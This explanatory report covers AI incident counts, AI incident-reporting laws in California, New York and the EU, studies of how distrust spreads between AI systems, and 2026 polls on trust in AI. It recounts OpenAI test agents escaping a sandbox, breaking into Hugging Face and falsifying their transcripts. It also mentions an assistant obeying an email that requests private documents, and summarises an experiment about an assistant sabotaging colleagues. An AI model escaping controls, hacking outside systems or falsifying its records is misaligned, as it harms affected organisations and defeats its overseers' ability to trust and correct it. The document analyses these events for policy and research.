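Incidents rose by half, but the number of tasks doubled, so the rate per task fell by a quarter. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their mail would want the rate. A government agency that has to investigate every incident would care more about the total.

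Even this rate covers only recorded incidents, so it can't show whether the true rate rose or fell. Suppose the database captured 10% of all incidents in the first year and 15% in the second, because more journalists were covering AI. There would then have been 2,000 incidents in each year, and the true rate would have halved. If the database had instead captured only 5% in the second year, that year's 300 entries would represent 6,000 incidents, and the true rate would have risen by half.

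A survey can avoid part of this problem because it also counts organisations where nothing went wrong. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so affected organisations seem to have had more incidents each. The survey excluded China, and respondents could report only incidents that they had noticed and recognised as involving AI.

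### What developers must report

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring developers to report failures that outsiders cannot see. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect in January 2026 and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
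- A catastrophic risk leads to harm. Under the law, such a risk exists when it is foreseeable that a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
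- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

News reports often simplify this list. Time's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but a single injury is enough for the first and third kinds.

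The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through the same portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides the link.

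SB 53's opening section states that public trust would "significantly benefit from access to information" about advanced AI, but the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which must begin by 1 January 2027. A reported incident might therefore never appear in a public database in a recognisable form.

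New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same four categories. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. It also keeps reports confidential, with anonymised summaries from 2028. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It therefore could not have applied to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, whatever its reporting threshold.

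The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Some incidents count even if nobody is injured, perhaps including a large theft of personal data. But one of these outcomes must have occurred, so an agent that escaped from a sandbox and harmed nobody would probably not count.

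### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four categories are easy to rule out, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the incident fits the deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, go through the category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and call the answer "far from clear". The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The condition that the test not be designed to provoke deception is arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking ability. They consider the last condition,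 a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

They wrote in July, and Snow spoke in early August. Later that month, outside investigators disclosed that the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the incident involved both on a small scale. Snow's answer may still be right, but he gave it before some of the most relevant evidence came out. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had qualified, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

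### Lower or higher thresholds

Arnold and Llerena argue for lower thresholds because the current rules require a developer to know too much before it reports. It may take an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and a report is supposed to help start that investigation. If a law covers only mass casualties, the government also learns little from reports that it would not learn from the news. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and failures of security controls even when nobody is hurt.

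New York's legislature had passed something close to this. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists triggers in the earlier bill that required no actual harm, including a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting without a user's request. The bill also required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says it would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, and he blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change to the bill. The incident probably did count as a critical control failure, but OpenAI could have disputed the evidence of increased risk, much as it could in California.

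Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the earlier bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her concern is reasonable for a phrase such as "behaviour other than at the request of a user", which might cover an agent that books the wrong gym class. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the law's approach "very light-touch" compared with an earlier bill that the state's governor had vetoed. Supporters of a high threshold can also argue that a small office would struggle to find the serious cases among thousands of minor ones.

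A low threshold might even discourage developers from looking for failures. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records does not have to report the incidents in them. Arnold and Llerena recognise a similar problem with risk assessments and suggest minimum requirements, so that companies cannot avoid a duty by doing less assessment. They would also allow anonymised reports that cover several incidents.

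California's SB 53 asks for only four pieces of information, so the effort of reporting is not a strong argument against a somewhat lower threshold. A better argument is that the wording could be vague, but legislators could address this by naming specific events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission. A short notice would be enough for most of these events, with a full account only for serious cases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law's purpose as gathering evidence for later policy. The current threshold does not serve that purpose well, because it excludes the best-known incident of the law's first year.

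In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour deadline and define four triggers, three of which can be met without any harm (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*).

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to reduce California's catastrophic-risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt. The bill would also require developers to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, which could bring similar cases to the state's attention.

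## How people generalise from one AI failure to others

Most people who hear about an incident do not use the product involved. Someone who has never used Replit may read that its coding agent deleted a live database, then hesitate to let their email assistant clear out old newsletters. This is a spillover of distrust from one AI system to another.

People may lose more trust in an AI system that makes a mistake than they would in a person who made the same mistake. They may also generalise more widely from the AI's mistake and lose trust in other AI systems. This second reaction is spillover, and it is easy to confuse with the first, but either can occur without the other. For example, a user could delete one assistant for good and install a competitor's the same afternoon.

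### Losing confidence in the system that failed

The best-known evidence that people punish machines for errors is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, and in the other two they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. In four of the studies, only some participants saw how the model performed before choosing.

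The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study. Their errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airlines. But people who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's forecasts. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, the group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

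Sunstein and Gaffe call this pattern "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it among five causes of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where algorithms do better. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, notes that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people compared the algorithm with their own estimate, and among experienced forecasters. Logg's findings are compatible with Dietvorst's, because Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model make mistakes.

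The extra penalty for an algorithm's errors may not last. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed people who received advice over several days. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than from a person, but this difference tended to fade.

### Failures at tasks that people find easy

A person who cannot count the letters in a word probably cannot summarise a long report either, but a language model may fail at the first task and do the second well. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people expect AI to follow the human pattern, so they treat failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad overall, and may then avoid a system that would have helped them.

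An earlier summary of the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that were less similar to what a person would expect to hear, even though these were no less informative than the other unhelpful answers. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) traces a similar finding to 2006, when researchers found that people underestimated object detectors that failed on easy-looking images.

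A newer test with generative AI did not find the expected larger drop in use after errors on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A questionnaire found that errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so errors may affect what people say about AI differently from what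 they will pay to use it.

When an AI assistant fails at a task that is easy for people, what its user should conclude depends on the task. A sensible human secretary would ignore a line in a stranger's email asking for the boss's bank statements. If an AI assistant obeys such a line, its user would be right to worry about giving it access to other private documents, but wrong to conclude that it writes bad letters.

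People also carry their opinion of an AI system from one task to the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When someone's rating of its accuracy after one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, though, people changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. So people can conclude too much from a striking failure and still react too slowly to a series of ordinary results.

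### Failures of government algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) is the largest set of experiments on spillover between systems, with 3,724 participants in 13 preregistered studies (the plans were recorded before the data were collected). In the first study, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

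The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. Further studies found gaps in the same direction, of about half a point to one point, for social security, unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints. The gaps ranged from about 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a random reader of the human story about 59% of the time for the smallest gap and 76% for the largest, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

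Some parents read about mistakes made by an algorithm, and others read about mistakes made by a person. The first group said they were less willing to apply for family benefits from an agency that used another algorithm than the second group were to apply to one that used another person. In a study about preventing child abuse, trust in a second police department averaged 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

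Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing humans as varied individuals and AI systems as much the same. In one study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing it at 4.46. These ratings statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failures. However, participants gave them after predicting whether the second system would fail, so the prediction may have influenced the ratings.

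A better test varies how similar the systems seem. When the researchers added a note that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. (One sentence in the paper describes this as a rise, but the averages show a fall.) Participants may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted, since the note explicitly described the algorithms as hard to group together. Even so, the result suggests that people generalise less if they have a reason to think systems differ.

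Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants expected fewer errors from a second algorithm if a person would make the final decision than if the algorithm worked alone (an average of 4.30 compared with 5.39). This is weaker evidence about spillover because only the second system had a human overseer, and people may have judged it safer for that reason alone.

Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. People who worked or had trained in technology still showed the effect, and scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not predict who generalised more. People who were uncomfortable with new technology tended to generalise more. Among those who were comfortable with it, the difference between generalising from algorithms and from humans was not statistically clear.

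None of the studies that the paper describes in detail includes a group that read about no failure, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the failure caused. Suppose people already rated the chance of error at 5.0 for any algorithm and 4.5 for any person, and the story raised both by 0.3. The ratings would then be 5.3 and 4.8, almost exactly as in the Arkansas study, even though people had generalised equally from both kinds of failure. The results of the study that described the algorithms as different partly answer this objection, because that description should not have removed a general dislike of algorithms.

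The objection applies most strongly to trust in agencies, because that trust can fall even when no AI system has failed. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that British participants trusted government less after reading descriptions that stressed the risks of handing public tasks to AI.

### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which Americans read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, facing a deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted colleagues' work. In the comparison version, the assistant did nothing wrong and installed ordinary software by the normal procedure.

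Participants rated how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally, how likely they were to act morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. In the first experiment, 720 participants rated chatbot assistants or human assistants as the group. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows average ratings of how likely the group was to act immorally, from 1 to 7.

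| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage affected opinions of both AIs and humans, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second, it affected only opinions of AIs. The other two measures followed the same pattern. For example, in the second experiment, the average rating of how much moral concern AIs deserve fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the small drop for humans could have been due to chance.

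In the second experiment, participants judged the AI assistant somewhat less harshly than the human assistant after the sabotage, but drew wider conclusions from what it did. They rated the AI at 5.17 for immorality and the human at 5.58. (For the first experiment, the paper states that people judged the chatbot more harshly than the human, but the averages it gives are 4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human.) Other research also finds that people are lenient towards machines when assigning blame. Longoni and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, were deciding whose forecasts would earn them money.

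"Double standard" may be too strong a term for the result. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They already knew that some people do terrible things, so they learned little from one more bad office assistant. Most have far less experience of AI, so a single example can reasonably change their opinion of it more. Manoli and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the idea that people see AIs as alike, but did not test either. They also simultaneously changed the name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups rated, so it is unclear which change made the human spillover disappear.

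### Newer studies and other settings

In 2026, Dai, Wang and colleagues reported four more experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. People again generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. This supports Longoni's main result in new settings, but the paper proposes a different cause, which is that people think AI is inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. The two explanations could both be right, but they suggest different remedies. A company could try to show that its system differs from the one that failed, or that its system can improve.

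In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied people who had used several algorithms first-hand for prediction tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of the study, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

Spillover may stop if people see a human as responsible. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician with AI support performed badly. Participants trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed, so the result is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a company that blames an employee for an incident, as Amazon did after its outage, may protect its AI's reputation whether or not the explanation is correct.

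These experiments only partly resemble the incidents of 2026. In most, participants read a paragraph or two about an imaginary or past event and gave ratings minutes later, often for well under a dollar. Many concerned benefit calculators or statistical models that could not send a message or run a command. The sabotage story is the closest to a security failure, but its assistant has a motive and no outsider is involved. No participants were told that one agent had leaked private mail through a missing control and then asked whether they would connect another agent to their own mail. People might generalise less from such an event, because they could blame the attacker, or more, because they might assume that every agent has the same weakness. National surveys cover real incidents, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single story as an experiment can.

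### When one failure is evidence about others

Generalising is a mistake only if the systems have nothing relevant in common. To use invented numbers, suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.3 probability that insecure practice is common to the whole field. If it is, each developer has a 0.5 chance of an incident in a given year. If it is not, the chance is 0.1. Before any news, she should put the chance of an incident at any one developer that year at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

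Then one developer has an incident. Ruth can update her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard that Biswas and colleagues used to judge their participants. She divides the probability that insecure practice is common and an incident happens (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) by the overall probability of an incident (0.22), which gives a 0.68 probability that insecure practice is common. The probability of an incident at another developer is now 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.37. She is right to trust that developer less, even though she has heard nothing about it.

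If each developer instead had its own risk of 0.22, with no shared cause, her estimate for the second developer would stay at 0.22 after the first incident. The table extends the example to other kinds of news.

| What Ruth knows | Belief that insecure practice is common | Expected chance at another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One developer had an incident | 0.68 | 0.37 |
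| Two developers had incidents | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| One had an incident and three did not | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The last row shows how news coverage can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Three developers without incidents cancel out the one with an incident, but newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. If Ruth hears only about the incident, she will estimate the chance at 0.37, when the full record supports 0.21. But a developer that has reported nothing may not have looked. Anthropic, for example, had not looked before July 2026. The lack of a report should therefore count as weaker evidence than a search that found nothing.

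Ruth could also react too little. If she moved only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, roughly as participants did in Biswas's experiment, her belief would stop at 0.49 and she would expect a chance of about 0.30. So an experiment that finds people generalising more from AI than from humans does not show that they generalise too much. To show that, the researchers would also need to know how closely the real systems were related.

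Longoni and colleagues think government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, because agencies use different contractors or build their own. But organisations sometimes share a product. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the example of hiring, where a candidate's prospects depend on all the companies that use the same algorithm.

AI agents often have flaws in common. For example, a successful attack on one copy of OpenClaw is strong evidence that other copies of the same version are vulnerable. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved the same supplier, but the table treats incidents as independent, so these three should raise Ruth's belief about the whole field by less than it suggests. OpenAI's agents escaped by a different route, but several developers had the same habit of testing models with some safeguards off.

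Even models from different developers can fail on the same problems. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compared which programming problems different models got wrong. The average correlation between their failures was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail on the same problems. If two models each fail on 20% of problems, a correlation of 0.41 means the second fails on about 53% of the problems the first gets wrong. These were programming problems, not attacks, so the correlation between security failures could be quite different.

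How far people should generalise from an incident depends on its cause, which the public may learn late. In the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission, readers had reason to suspect any developer with sufficiently capable models. The admission narrowed that suspicion. After OpenAI published a detailed report in August, people could ask more specifically whether other developers' sandboxes also share a service that can reach the internet.

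## What opinion polls show about incidents and trust

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Americans were already worried in February and June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the summer's security incidents may not explain these results.

### What the polls asked

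Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed US adults at least three times during the year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 people who answered between 17 and 23 February. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) uses a survey of 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June. Pew surveyed another 5,273 people from 12 to 18 October.

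Other pollsters published results in September and early October. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and the Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran from 24 to 28 September.

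These polls measured several different attitudes:

| Attitude | Result | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI's work | 60% are uncomfortable with AI in healthcare tasks such as diagnosis, and 30% are comfortable | June | Yam and colleagues |
| Trust in AI companies | About 60% are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | February | Gottfried and colleagues |
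| Trust in the companies' leaders | 74% have little or no trust | Published in September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Trust in the government as regulator | 67% have little or no confidence | February | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Trust in political parties on AI | 39% trust neither main party to do a good job | September | Labow |
| Fear of future harm | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Published in September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
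| Expected effect on data security | 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure | February | Gottfried and colleagues |

The two results about companies, 60% and 74% distrust, don't necessarily show a rise, because Pew asked about the companies and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. Someone can dislike a chief executive and still expect the company's engineers to be careful.

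The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who thinks this very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned, so the figure does not show that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned a drawback, the result is more informative than one from a simple question about whether safety is good. But it does not measure distrust, since people who trust airlines also want planes inspected.

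### Questions about security

Pew asked two questions directly about security, both before July. In one, 71% expected their personal information to become less secure. In the other, Yam and colleagues found that about half of Americans thought AI would worsen the security of patients' health information. The answers may also reflect worries about companies collecting more data or criminals using AI, neither of which requires a failure in an AI system's own controls.

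None of the questions described here named an incident or asked whether people had heard of one. The closest after July was Quinnipiac's question about whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after a summer of news about agents breaking into companies, 52% worried more about humans and 33% about agents. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Either worry could have grown over the summer, but a single poll cannot show a change.

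### June answers in August headlines

Some of the polls that the press covered after the incidents were conducted before them. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Pew published *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), an analysis of its June survey. The survey found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew had finished collecting answers on 28 June, 18 days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

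Pew has asked this question since 2021:

| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and has barely changed since. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the rise from 50% to 52% could be due to chance.

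Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, concluded from the rise in concern since 2021 that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But Pew's June survey asked about concern and excitement, not trust, and a person can be concerned about losing a job to AI because they trust it to do the work well. Almost all of the rise happened in one year, though people kept seeing more of AI over the next three.

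### Before and after July

Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question in March and September, before and after July. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes these results as "little changed" from March. This is the best evidence against a large fall in the public's opinion of AI.

Similar results in two polls do not rule out a small change in opinion. If 1,000 people answer each poll and about half choose a given answer, the result has to change by more than 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A question about whether AI will do more harm than good may also miss a change in trust, because someone who answered "more harm" in March could trust AI even less in September and give the same answer.

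Pew's October survey suggests the opposite. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried about AI moving too fast. Expectations about AI's effects on the environment and school education also became much more negative, driven by young adults. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models probably wouldn't make people worry more about schools or the environment. The worry about speed could have more to do with the incidents, but it could also have grown at any time between Pew's surveys.

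The 64% who told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast are also hard to compare with the 63% who told Pew in February that it was advancing too quickly, because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while 99% of AP-NORC's chose too fast, about right or too slow. The totals are almost the same, but among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% (63 out of 84) in Pew's poll and about 65% in AP-NORC's.

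The same two polls can show a rise of one point or a fall of ten, depending on how unsure respondents are counted. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 77% of respondents chose either slowing down or stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. That is 13 points more than AP-NORC's figure in the same month, and the question wording probably explains much of the difference.

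Wiz's report on Moltbook's open database and the first counts of malicious OpenClaw add-ons came out only weeks before Pew's February survey. If those stories had already lowered trust, comparing February with October would understate the total effect of the year's incidents.

The claim that the summer's incidents lowered trust is therefore plausible but unproven. Pew's results show that opinion of AI became more negative during 2026, but not that people became less willing to rely on it or that the incidents caused the change.

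### Other causes of worry

Concern about jobs is the best-documented alternative explanation. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that in June, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. That increase came before July, but if it continued into the autumn, it could have made people more negative about AI without any security incident.

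The congressional election campaign was also under way. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that data centres had become prominent in major races. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so voters may have connected AI with their own bills. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom they interviewed, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and also mentioned the film "Terminator". A person can have several reasons for thinking AI is developing too fast, and a poll question about its speed does not separate them.

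Party loyalty may affect the answers too. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of people who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026, and that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans. The presidency changed hands between those polls, so some of the apparent distrust of AI regulation may be distrust of the current administration.

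Warnings from inside the industry are harder to separate from the incidents. The leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown, and some employees resigned publicly. If a break-in prompted a resignation that worried a voter, the break-in indirectly caused that worry. An analyst who subtracted the effect of resignations would underestimate the effect of the break-in.

### Monthly measurements

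When surveys are months apart, many things could explain a change in opinion between them, but more frequent surveys can narrow the possibilities. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They surveyed 12,933 people in total, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like…" and then answered three questions about trust in AI and five about willingness to use it.

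A computer program scored how friendly (warmth) and how capable (competence) the metaphors made AI seem, by comparing them with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. Pew's measure of concern stayed almost level between 2023 and 2024, so people could come to see AI as friendlier without worrying less about its spread.

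The percentages make these trends look more precise than they are. The correlation between warmth and time was 0.62, but with only 12 monthly averages, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.88. The program also made some odd mistakes, such as scoring "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Such mistakes matter less in an average of 1,000 metaphors, provided the program makes them equally often every month.

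The metaphors were related to trust. The date, people's use of AI and their demographic characteristics explained 12% of the variation in trust between participants, and adding their metaphors and the program's scores raised this to 21%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and bad news about security could be one of many missing influences. One participant mentioned security, predicting that AI would mostly "advance data security violations" by companies that already make too much money.

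A monthly series like this could show whether trust dropped after an incident and how soon it recovered, but this one ended in August 2024, a month before the flaw in ChatGPT's memory became public and almost two years before the Hugging Face attack. Technical problems also left gaps in July 2023 and from May to July 2024. If an incident had happened during the three-month gap, the researchers could have seen only its lasting effect, mixed with the effects of other events up to August.

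### How to isolate the effect of an incident

A survey that is already under way when news breaks offers a better test. A pollster who had questioned people every day from 12 to 29 July 2026 could compare answers from before Hugging Face's announcement on the 16th, between then and OpenAI's admission on the 21st, and after that. Job fears and electricity bills would hardly have changed in that time. The survey would have to stop by the 29th because Anthropic disclosed its own incidents the next day.

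This design could also test for the spillover that researchers have found in experiments. If people suspected every developer while the culprit was unknown, trust in Google or Anthropic should have dropped after the 16th and partly recovered after the 21st.

People who answer a survey on its first day may differ from those who need reminders. They may be older, for example, or more interested in the news. The pollster could reduce this problem by inviting a new random group each day and giving every group the same number of days to reply. The pollster could also ask about something the news should not affect, such as trust in dentists. If trust in dentists fell as much as trust in AI, the people answering had probably changed, or something else had made them gloomier.

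An incident's effect on trust is hard to detect in polls, mainly because many people miss the news. In an invented example, 45% of people trust AI agents before an announcement, 30% of the public hears about it within a week, and trust among those people falls by 5 points. Trust among the whole public then falls by only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. The pollster would need about 8,500 people before the announcement and 8,500 after it just to get a margin of error as small as that change. None of the American polls described here was that large.

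A pollster with a permanent panel, like Pew's, could question the same people before and after an attack and ask them afterward whether they had heard about it. If trust fell by 8 points among those who had heard and by 3 among those who had not, the 5-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of hearing about the attack. It would still include the effect of other AI news, such as layoffs and resignations, that the first group was more likely to see.

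Pollsters could also show a randomly chosen half of the respondents a short, accurate account of an incident before asking about trust. Job fears and party loyalty should then be about equally common in both halves. But like the spillover experiments, this would measure only an immediate reaction, and some people in the other half would already know about the incident.

### Using AI while worrying about it

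Americans are using chatbots more but remain worried about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. The exact increase is uncertain because Pew changed the question in between, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. Before the wording changed, the share using ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

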